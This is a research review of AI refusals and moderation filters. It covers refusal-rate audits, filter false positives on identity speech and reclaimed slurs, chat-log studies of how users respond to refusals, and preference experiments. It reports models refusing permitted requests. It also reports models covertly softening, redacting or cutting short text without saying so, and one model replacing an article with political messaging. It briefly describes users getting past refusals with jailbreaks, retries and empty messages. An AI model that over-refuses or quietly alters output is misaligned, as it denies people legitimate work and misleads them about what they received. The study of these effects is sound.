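GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-5 1.2%. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the articles on the topics that China censors. Many of its refusals were error codes with the message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a separate filter on DeepSeek's own service. The Oversight Board used DeepSeek's models on Google's servers, so it wouldn't have encountered that filter.

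Dai and colleagues saw two sudden changes in the late summer of 2025 that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't increase. In the first week of September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the articles on abortion to refusing 20%, which was only two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

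Because the numbers were small, the researchers ran some of the abortion articles through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it hadn't refused that article before. It never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. These results make a real change on abortion fairly likely, and they also show how easily a single run can mislead. The Texas legislature passed a bill on abortion medication that same week, but the timing is the only evidence of a connection.

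For a writer, an unannounced change means that last month's experience may no longer apply.

### Refusals that users may not notice

The drop in refusal rate from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 fits OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less, but almost all of the drop came from refusals that cited the article's length. These made up about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's. Without them, both models had refusal rates slightly above 1%, so the drop is weaker evidence than it first appears. However, length may not have been the real reason for some of these refusals. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, saying it was too long, yet it repeated more than 380 longer ones.

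The rates also leave out every response in which the model failed to do the task but didn't openly refuse. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary instead of the text or removed the parts it treated as a problem. In other cases, a model agreed to repeat the whole article but stopped partway. DeepSeek once replaced an article about Taiwan with a passage describing the island as an "inalienable part of China". Sorting these responses took so much manual work that the researchers excluded them from the regular monitoring. A company could therefore lower its refusal rate in an audit like this by training its model to summarise and redact instead of refusing.

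A hidden refusal probably affects users differently from an open one. Someone who doesn't notice that a text has been softened has no reason to expect a block or stop asking, but their writing still comes out milder than they intended. The researchers could catch the changes because they had the original article, but a user who asks for a new scene about a massacre has nothing to compare it with, and can't easily tell whether the restraint is the model's style or a restriction.

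In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half were challenged books, which Americans had tried to get removed from schools or libraries, according to the American Library Association, and half had no such record. Of the 40,800 responses collected in February 2026, only 30 (0.07%) were refusals, and 27 of those concerned challenged books. Cautionary phrases such as "mature content" were more common, appearing in 44.6% of the responses about challenged books and 33.3% of the others.

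The authors call this a shift from refusal to warning, but they collected data at only one point in time, so they inferred the shift from the low refusal rate. A warning also isn't always a sign of excessive caution. The authors estimate that about 65% of the challenged books contain sexual content, compared with 5% of the others, so a model that describes the books accurately will use the word "explicit" more often for the challenged ones. The gap was widest, at 19 percentage points, when the model was asked why people had challenged the book, and answering that practically requires mentioning its objectionable content.

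Responses mentioned sexual content for 87.5% of the challenged books, well above the estimated 65%, which is a better sign of exaggeration. This is still uncertain, because the researchers' keyword search also found such mentions for 44.5% of the unchallenged books and may have counted sentences saying that a book contained no sexual content.

The study is good evidence that these models would discuss *Gender Queer* or *Lolita* with a parent or teacher. But Yu and colleagues never asked for fiction, so the study doesn't show whether the models would help somebody write a book like either one.

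The Oversight Board found another kind of caution in responses that it counted as answers. When models gave an opinion on protesting, they were more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest in restrictive countries than in permissive ones. The reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 such responses about restrictive countries and in 18 of the 145 about permissive ones. Most answers to the opinion questions were a single word, so a user who saw only "no" might take it as a judgment on the protest's cause when the reasoning concerned the protester's safety.

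### Violence on television and in the news

Separate moderation filters make different mistakes from models trained to refuse. In the Wikipedia audit, 81.5% of the content that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged was flagged for violence. Dai and colleagues found that the endpoint flagged an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, an article on human rights in Turkmenistan, and many descriptions of police dramas. OpenAI's description of the endpoint distinguishes extremely graphic violence from permitted neutral depictions, and these articles seem to be the latter.

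Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) had already tested television more directly in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They had GPT write 3,309 synopses for 100 popular American shows and ran them through OpenAI's moderation system. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, the system flagged a substantial share, and the rate varied by genre. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*, the university's account of the research, adds that the system blocked even some scripts rated PG. Age ratings are a useful comparison because they show what a different institution had already judged suitable for a family audience.

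These results are from 2024, and a flag from the endpoint doesn't always mean a block, because the product's developer decides what to do with the score. Still, crime drama is one of the most popular television genres. If a filter reacts to violence in a synopsis regardless of how the story treats it, it will affect many ordinary scriptwriters as well as those who test the limits of good taste.

### Whose speech the filters flag

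A sentence can also trigger a filter because of whom it mentions. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation services, four of them intended for generative AI. The services wrongly flagged text about identity more often than other text. Their reasons for flagging it followed stereotypes. The services were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

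Hartmann and colleagues measured error rates in their 2024 tests of five commercial services. They used four collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or not. ToxiGen contains subtle, partly machine-written statements, Civil Comments has longer comments, HateXplain has short posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes. The table gives the share of non-hateful texts that each service flagged:

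| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% |

Perspective API, a free service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had a false-positive rate of 1.2% on one collection of text and 42.3% on another. A filter's false-positive rate therefore depends heavily on the text that users send. Somebody who writes short, angry, informal posts can expect far more wrong flags than somebody who writes in full paragraphs.

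Google's service had the worst result for any single group. The auditors gave it 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. It flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the identity words themselves were responsible by swapping them and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A harmless sentence that scored 0.3 would then exceed a threshold of 0.5. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised the score by only 0.05, and terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly.

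The auditors also read a sample of 928 false positives to work out what had gone wrong. For OpenAI's filter, 15% were neutral sentences containing an identity term, 10% involved reclaimed slurs and 7% involved dialects such as African American English. These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't measure how often the filter flags harmless sentences in those dialects. The auditors also judged 10% of the supposed mistakes to be hateful after all and were unsure about another 13%, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

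The companies sell these services mainly for checking what people post online, and some of the services have changed since 2024. OpenAI's is the most relevant to chatbots because of its link to ChatGPT. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a memoir about growing up gay, or with dialogue in African American English, would be sending the kind of text these filters misjudged.

### Reclaimed slurs

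Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur for that group, using it with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested newer filters on this with 300 social media posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a collection in which at least five people from the relevant community judged each post. Every post contained the n-word, a slur for gay men or a slur for women, and the annotators considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed.

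WildGuard, a filter from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed use as a harmful request. It also flagged nearly all the derogatory uses, so it was in effect detecting the word. The test isn't entirely fair to WildGuard, because its developers designed it to check conversations with chatbots and the posts weren't requests. But a novelist who pastes a page of dialogue into a chatbot might be sending the filter something quite similar.

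The other systems did better, but still poorly. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's judgment on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the slur for women and worst on the n-word, where almost all scored below zero. Black writers would therefore face more of these errors than others.

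The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, but a filter that reads only the post doesn't have that information. The same words from an outsider might be abuse. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information, and a better classifier wouldn't remove it without also having information about the writer, which many people would rather not give.

Chance and Chang also tried explaining reclaimed language to the systems. For Google's ShieldGemma, they added a sentence to the written policy saying that such language isn't a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The filter recognised more reclaimed uses, but they conclude that it had mostly become more lenient, not learned to tell the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the added sentence may have helped a little. But it mostly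 worked like a higher threshold, with the same risk of letting more abuse through.

### The same sentence in different systems

How often a user's legitimate writing gets refused depends on which filter the product's developer chose. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups and found that the systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores, especially for some groups.

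The Annenberg School for Communication gives an example from Fasching and Lelkes's research: a sentence that called everyone in a group great people but used a slur for the group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a filter from the French company Mistral treated the sentence as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the praise. A writer who uses a slur affectionately might therefore find that one product blocks the text and another accepts the same text.

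## Conversation logs: what users do after a refusal

Unlike audits, conversation logs show what the user wrote next, if anything. Two public collections have supplied most of the evidence. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research website where people could try many models in the spring and summer of 2023. WildChat has 4.8 million conversations between OpenAI's models and people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

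Comparing how often users continue a chat after a refusal and after an answer can badly misstate the refusal's effect. In the LMSYS chats with Koala-13b, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. But people who send the sort of prompt that Koala refuses tend to leave early whatever it replies. When Kireyev adjusted for this in the *RAW* study, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The bias can also run the other way. In one sample of GPT-4o-mini chats, users seemed about 2 points more likely to continue after a refusal. With the adjustment, they seemed about 5 points less likely, though that figure is also uncertain.

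A company could avoid the problem by refusing requests at random, but it would then have to answer some risky ones on purpose. Kireyev instead looked for refusals that had already happened by chance.

### One prompt, two outcomes

Trained refusals depend partly on chance. If a model refuses one of two identical prompts purely by chance, the users who get the refusal don't otherwise differ from those who get the answer, so the log contains a small natural experiment on the effects of refusal.

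In one of Kireyev's examples, two conversations with Vicuna-13b, another early open model, began with the same request for a speech of the kind that gangsters give to their younger brothers, "a little more violent". The user who was refused sent nothing more, while the user who got an answer continued the conversation. A single pair proves very little, since people leave conversations for many reasons, but the largest samples contain hundreds of close pairs.

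To use them, Kireyev needed three pieces of information about each conversation:

- **Whether the model refused.** GPT-5.4-mini read the first answer and labelled it. OpenAI's content filter rejected some of these labelling requests, which was arguably a false positive in itself, and Kireyev then relied on WildGuard, which can detect refusals as well as harmful requests. Where both systems gave a label, they agreed 89% of the time.
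- **What the prompt was like.** An embedding model turned each prompt into 1,024 numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kireyev added the risk score from OpenAI's moderation system and kept only prompts that scored above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there.
- **Whether the user came back.** The outcome is whether the conversation has a third message, which is the user's second. Even an empty message counts.

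The embedding matters because prompts with the same risk score can have nothing else in common. When Kireyev matched prompts on the score alone, a request for Python code to "destroy world" was paired with an exam question about a facial nerve.

### How the estimate works

Close matching throws away most of the data, so Kireyev's main estimate uses every conversation in the sample and relies on two predictions for each. One, *m*, is the chance that the user would have sent another message if the model had answered. The other, *e*, is the chance that the model would refuse this prompt. Machine-learning models make both predictions after training on other conversations. If *Y* is 1 when the user actually sent another message and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of refusals, then

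effect = (1/*N*) × [ sum over refused conversations of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered conversations of (*e*/(1 − *e*)) × (*Y* − *m*) ].

The first sum measures how far users fell short of the prediction after a refusal. The prediction may be off, though, and the answered conversations show by how much, because there *m* can be compared directly with what users did. The second sum therefore subtracts the error. It gives the most weight to answered prompts that the model would probably have refused, since these most resemble the refused ones. Statisticians call this kind of estimate doubly robust: with enough data it is correct if either *m* or *e* is accurate, even if the other is wrong. (The formula is a rearrangement of the one in Kireyev's worked example. The method section prints a different one, for the average effect over all conversations.)

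In the worked example, a user asked GPT-4 Turbo for the synopsis of an episode in which the heroine of Disney's *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. Ten conversations in the sample open with this prompt, and the model refused in nine of them. In one of the refused conversations, *m* was 0.293 and the user left, which adds −0.293 to the first sum. In the conversation where the model complied, *m* was 0.371, *e* was 0.497, and the user also left, which adds about 0.37 to the total after weighting. This is evidence against blaming the refusal, because the user left even after getting the synopsis. The total for all 36,410 conversations, divided by the 5,943 refusals, is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

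The method fails if refused and answered conversations still differ systematically after these adjustments. For example, the embedding might miss a phrase typical of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into dropping its rules). If that phrase triggers refusals and the people who use it are unusually persistent, refusals will appear to discourage users less than they actually do.

Kireyev used a method developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. By chance alone, each conversation in a matched pair would be equally likely to be the refused one. A hidden factor of strength 3 could change those odds from even to 3 to 1. In six of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, only a stronger factor would overturn the matched result. The main estimate found no clear effect in two of those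 six, so the check supports four of the seven losses.

### Seven losses and six unclear results

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and traffic sample, and 13 of those combinations gave a reasonably precise estimate. The table shows the seven combinations with a clear loss. "Risky" marks WildChat samples that Kireyev filled with prompts the moderation system had scored as risky. "Ordinary" marks a sample of general WildChat traffic, in which only the risky prompts are counted. The two columns of rates are approximate and are derived from figures in Kireyev's test for labelling errors.

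| Model and sample | Sent another message, if answered | Sent another message, after refusal | Loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | 34% | 17% | 17.4 (6.5 to 28.3) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky | 28% | 14% | 13.4 (7.1 to 19.7) |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | 30% | 18% | 11.9 (7.7 to 16.0) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky | 31% | 21% | 9.8 (4.9 to 14.8) |
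| GPT-4o, ordinary | 18% | 10% | 7.6 (2.7 to 12.6) |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 30% | 22% | 7.1 (1.4 to 12.7) |
| GPT-4o, risky | 10% | 7% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |

Most users would have stopped after one exchange even if the model had answered, but refusals had a large effect on those who would have continued. On the two oldest versions of GPT-4, a refusal roughly halved the chance that a user sent another message. The Vicuna-13b result is the least robust of the seven. When Kireyev repeated the analysis using only WildGuard's labels, that effect shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer clear, while the other six results persisted.

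The loss falls across the three GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. This may not mean that refusals became less off-putting, because the intervals overlap a great deal and each release had different users at a different time. As a share of the expected follow-ups, the loss was nearly the same for the first two releases, 51% and 49%, and then fell to about 32%. On the riskiest tenth of prompts, the refusal rate rose from 11% to 42% and then fell to 26%, so the later models didn't simply refuse less.

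After GPT-4o refusals, users' follow-up rate was 7.6 percentage points lower in ordinary traffic and 2.9 points lower in the risky sample. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using the model. Some of the gap arises because people in the risky sample were already less likely to continue, so their rate had less room to fall. Relative to each group's starting rate, the drops are 42% and 29%, which are proportionally much closer.

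The six unclear results aren't all unclear for the same reason. GPT-4.1-mini's estimate of −0.2 points has a very narrow interval, but it is weak evidence that users didn't mind refusals. Kireyev's figures imply that only about 2% of them would have sent another message after an answer, so refusals could hardly lower that share. The figure for GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic is about 3%. These shares are probably low because many of the "users" were programs. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes of templated prompts in the later part of WildChat, for jobs such as translation, and dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. All of the GPT-4.1-mini conversations fall in the period they dropped.

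For GPT-4o-mini on the risky sample, the estimated loss is 4.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 11.5 to a gain of 1.8. Koala's loss of 3.1 points narrowly misses statistical significance. The estimate is almost exactly zero for Llama-13b, the only model without chat or safety training. Kireyev takes this as a hint that safety training causes the losses after refusals. But with WildGuard's labels, Llama-13b shows a small, statistically significant loss of 2.4 points, so this evidence is weak.

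### Leaving and retrying can cancel out

The sixth unclear result is odd because a refusal by GPT-3.5 Turbo on the risky sample seemed to raise the chance of another message, by 8.2 percentage points. The interval is wide, from −5.9 to 22.2 points, because many of the conversations came from the same people and a few persistent users could change the result.

Kireyev used an AI model to sort the messages that followed refusals. In 78% of the GPT-3.5 Turbo messages that contained any text, users retried the refused request or escalated it, for instance by asking the model to play a character without rules. The share across all 13 combinations was also 78%, so this doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's results differed.

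Empty messages are a better explanation for the apparent gain. In this sample, 41% of the follow-ups to a refusal had no text, compared with at most 5.5% in any other sample. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, the model frequently produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different people, the gain shrank to 1.9 points and could easily have been zero.

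Opposite reactions to a refusal can cancel out in an average, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that users ignored the refusal. Suppose that, of every 100 users, a refusal causes 10 to leave who would otherwise have continued, and another 10 to try again who would otherwise have left satisfied. The average effect is zero, although a fifth of the users changed what they did.

The messages from all 13 combinations also give the most direct picture of what people do when they stay:

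| Follow-up message, where it had text | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rewords or refines the request | 58% | 83% |
| Tries a jailbreak or escalates | 20% | 7% |
| Starts a new topic | 10% | 8% |
| Complains without retrying | 8% | 1% |
| Thanks, small talk or other | 4% | 2% |

After a refusal, only about one in ten users moved on to something else within the conversation. The largest category combines users who sent the same words again with users who changed them, so it doesn't show how many kept their meaning and how many settled for something milder. When the AI had answered instead of refusing, this category mostly consists of ordinary refinement, such as asking for a longer version.

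Kireyev argues that seven losses is a conservative count, because some of the people who stayed were only fighting the refusal and not getting any use out of the model. That seems right, but message counts are also a poor measure of satisfaction. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot that collected users' own notes alongside their chats, includes a participant who sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about a tenth of what the model said was inaccurate.

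### Which refusals the figures describe

Kireyev's estimates cover all refusals, including those where the model was unable to do the task. The prompts include the gangster speech and the cartoon synopsis, but also well-known jailbreaks and fill-in-the-blank requests for things to shout at the neighbours. Nobody sorted the requests into legitimate and harmful ones, so the estimated losses don't measure the effect of false positives alone. That effect could be larger, because people with an honest purpose may resent a refusal more, or smaller, because they can explain themselves or find an innocent wording more easily than someone who wants something harmful.

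The refusals also came from the model's training rather than from a filter, and Kireyev's method would be hard to use on many filters. A filter that scores only the prompt treats identical prompts alike, so there are no pairs to compare. There is some room for chance when a filter checks the model's answers, because answers to the same prompt vary.

Very strict models cause the same difficulty. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and nearly half of them had a more than 90% chance of being refused, so there were few answered conversations to compare with. Its estimated loss was 24.5 points, larger than any in the table, but the interval was too wide for Kireyev to include it in the main results. Leaving out the most predictable refusals and answers reduced the estimate to 18 points. For Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, the estimated loss was 25.1 points, with an interval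 from a loss of 53.4 to a gain of 3.2. The strictest models may well lose the most users after a refusal, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish it.

How a model refuses could also matter. On the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. The intervals overlap, and the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of requests, so this result only justifies testing the wording in an experiment.

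The newest of these models dates from April 2025, and most are from 2023 and 2024, when people had less experience with chatbots and fewer alternatives to switch to.

### Trying again in a new conversation

In Kireyev's figures, a user who retries a refused request in a new chat counts as having left, and such retries may be quite common. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) collected 275,635 story prompts from WildChat and tracked versions of the same prompt across conversations. They treated two prompts as versions of each other if at least half of all the three-word sequences in the pair appeared in both. For 94.2% of the prompts they could trace to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation.

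Most of those edits changed a plot or swapped one character for another, and had nothing to do with refusals. But because these users habitually opened a new chat for each version, the end of a conversation is weak evidence that someone gave up, at least for fiction.

Users had a good reason to start a new conversation after a refusal. Sending the same prompt again succeeded 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the old one, among users who tried both. In the old conversation, the model's input still includes the earlier refusal, which may make it more likely to refuse again.

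Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the previous text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. The 9-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much refusals increase plain retrying, but it covers only people who submitted another prompt afterwards and excludes those who left and never came back.

The retries are also little help in understanding political satire or crime fiction, because roughly nine in ten refusals concerned explicit stories. The models refused about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others, and 43.5% of all story prompts were explicit. Deshmukh and colleagues counted body humour as "explicit" along with sexual and fetish content, so the explicit prompts include some comedy. Users revised explicit stories more than other stories even when the model never refused, which suggests that much of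 their persistence came from interest in the material rather than from trying to overcome refusals.

Some users prepared for a refusal before they received one. Deshmukh and colleagues looked for the first jailbreak in each family of related prompts and found it in the opening version 83% of the time. These users expected a block and tried to get past it, whereas in the simple model of the decision to ask, people who expect a block either soften the request or drop it.

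The study is less informative about softening. If a novelist turns a poisoning into a fall down the stairs and rewrites the prompt around it, the two versions may share too few phrases for the method to connect them. Deshmukh and colleagues did test whether prompts became more or less distinctive over a series of revisions, and found no change. This is close to the test that Penney's theory of conformity suggests, but they included only series in which the model answered both the first and the last prompt, which leaves out people who gave up after a refusal.

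Few other researchers have studied refusals in chat logs, partly because they tend to filter refusals out. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures that users don't complain about. It excluded chats with an immediate refusal and no real exchange, as well as chats tagged as explicit or adversarial.

### Whether people come back

Researchers need to follow the same person for weeks to see whether a refusal affects later use. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, did this with 36 American undergraduates who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. The closest thing to a refusal in their data is what they call a stated limitation, where ChatGPT says it can't do something. These made up about 7% of all turns, and most concerned ability, such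 as having no access to current news.

Two students' conversations with ChatGPT show the range of reactions to a refusal. One student asked it to answer an interview question about why it was qualified for a job in a student residence, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer such a question and got a usable outline, followed by a sample answer. The other student asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book. When ChatGPT said it couldn't see images, the student replied with an insult and the conversation ended.

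Across the group, students used ChatGPT less after weeks with more stated limitations. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with about 12 fewer interactions the following week, and an increase in students' own rewording and correcting was associated with a similar drop. This is some evidence that having to reword requests discourages later use, even when the rewording works. However, heavy coursework one week and none the next could produce the same pattern. The students also knew that most of these limits were technical, which may be less discouraging than being told a request is inappropriate.

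The same study also found that students who encountered more statements of ChatGPT's limitations kept using it for longer. Ammari and colleagues suggest that those who learned to work around the limits stayed. This result deserves little weight because the statistical model had 23 predictors for 36 students and treated the end of each donated history as the point where the student stopped using ChatGPT. Many students had presumably just donated their data and kept using it.

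Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term departures came after a single exchange where the bot made no progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. That fits the idea that one early block can be enough to make a user leave. But we can't tell how much the failures contributed without knowing how many people had a bad exchange and stayed.

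Refusals probably matter most for newcomers, who are hard to find in the public logs. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that WildChat as a whole resembled Copilot's heaviest users. In the calculation of early blocks, people with a long record of good answers were the least likely to give up after a bad one. If real users behave similarly, WildChat will understate how much refusals discourage lighter users.

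Hicke and Tomlinson also found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in any one person's use, and heavy users had stood out from the start. They didn't look at refusals, so this stability could mean that a few bad experiences make little difference, or that people decide early what a chatbot is good for and don't reconsider.

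One participant in *MonitrLLM* said that after some frustrating answers, which were poor rather than refused, they "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well." In a log, those tasks would look like a run of successful conversations.

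## What users say: votes, experiments and interviews

Conversation logs show whether a user left after a refusal, but rarely why. The user may have been annoyed, found what they needed elsewhere, or decided never to ask a chatbot for that sort of thing again. To find out, researchers have to ask people. So far they have mostly asked people to choose between answers, rate refusals or describe how they work with AI. Hardly any of this research looks at separate filters.

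### Choosing between two answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two AI models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. To find the refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them. The classifier categorised 88% of a test set correctly. In an "ethical" refusal, the model objects to the request, and in a "technical" refusal, it lacks the ability or information to do the task. In a disclaimer, the model expresses one of these reservations but still attempts the task.

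| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters almost never preferred an ethical refusal to another model's normal answer. After adjusting for the models involved and for features of both answers, such as length, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning the vote by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21.

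Many of the refusals look like false positives. OpenAI's moderation endpoint didn't flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Pasch concludes that people mind a refusal less when the request is clearly sensitive. That may be true, but the difference could also arise because the other model was probably more likely to refuse flagged prompts too, and a refusal does much better against another refusal than against an answer. Ties were also more common on flagged prompts (45% against 38%), as we'd expect if both models often refused.

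Pasch also recommends detailed, relevant refusals over formulaic ones. Ethical refusals won about 9 percentage points more often when they were one standard deviation longer, and 1.6 points more often when they were one standard deviation closer in meaning to the prompt. However, extra length added about 8 points across all answers. Voters seem to like longer text in general, so the 9-point gain is weak evidence that explaining a refusal wins them over.

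These votes don't show that anybody would stop asking. A voter has both answers on the screen and loses nothing by rejecting one. Suppose two people each ask for a comic speech insulting their mayor, and one model refuses while the other writes it. Both people vote for the speech, even though, with only the stricter model, one would have reworded the request and the other would have given up on political jokes. A 4% win rate for refusals shows that nearly everyone prefers an answer, but it doesn't measure how strongly. Refusals had much smaller effects in the logs, where users could leave.

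In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) use Arena votes to statistically model people's preference for making risky prompts as well as their choice between answers. They assume that refusals can affect which models people use and whether they make safe or risky prompts. This is plausible, but the votes alone can't confirm it because the data contain only prompts that people submitted.

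### How much the wording matters

Experiments can hold the request constant and change only the response. Wester, Schrills and colleagues compared several styles of denial in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (2024). Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative or redirecting ones.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also included full answers, so their results show how much of the damage comes from the wording and how much from the refusal itself. They recruited 480 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person tried four chatbots and sent two prepared questions to each, one with an innocent motive and one with a malicious motive that the researchers assigned. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table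 book, or might want material to offend a particular group. The chatbot gave one of five prepared responses:

- a full answer
- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- a vague partial answer that didn't mention that anything was missing

After each response, participants rated it on several scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are derived from the effects the researchers published.

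| Response | Likely to keep using the chatbot | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.49 | 5.52 | 2.30 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.28 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.30 | 2.84 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 3.24 | 2.78 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.51 | 2.07 | 5.15 |

A bare refusal lowered people's stated willingness to keep using the chatbot by almost 3 points. Adding a reason reduced that drop by 0.8 points, so by this measure about a quarter of the drop depends on how the chatbot refuses and the rest comes from the refusal itself.

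The vague partial answer recovered about 60% of the loss, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as the best way to refuse. But it differs from the other refusals in more than wording, because it gives people some of what they asked for and hides that it leaves out the rest. Its ratings are higher partly because people don't know what is missing. As with the hidden refusals in the audits, someone who doesn't notice the gap has no reason to reword the request or try another tool.

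The experiment also allows a comparison between false positives and justified refusals. Zheng and colleagues write that people with malicious motives reacted worse to being refused, but their coefficients imply the opposite. Their statistical model has a separate term for any mismatch between motive and response, such as a refusal of an innocent request. Relative to an innocent request that received a full answer, the terms for willingness to keep using the chatbot add up to −2.73 − 0.74 = −3.47 points for a bare refusal of an innocent request and −2.73 + 0.41 − 0.50 = −2.82 points for a bare refusal of a malicious one. People with an innocent motive were therefore about 0.65 points less willing to continue. The gap was similar when the chatbot gave a reason (0.59), smaller when it offered an alternative (0.27) and close to zero when it gave a vague partial answer (0.09).

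This is some evidence that false positives put people off more than justified refusals do, which we couldn't tell from the logs. It isn't strong, because the participants were acting out a motive and didn't need the answers. The questions also looked harmless, so a refusal must have seemed odd. One was about the benefits of a balanced diet, which few real filters would block.

### One refusal among many answers

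Most people encounter refusals among mostly ordinary answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated this by showing each of 599 participants in the US answers to 18 general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, with or without a reason. Half of the remaining answers were true and half were deliberately false.

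When there were only two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be chance. An explanation may therefore help least when the same tool keeps refusing, which is when a user needs it most. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

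Yet the refusals did not clearly change participants' final ratings of the whole system, which averaged 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

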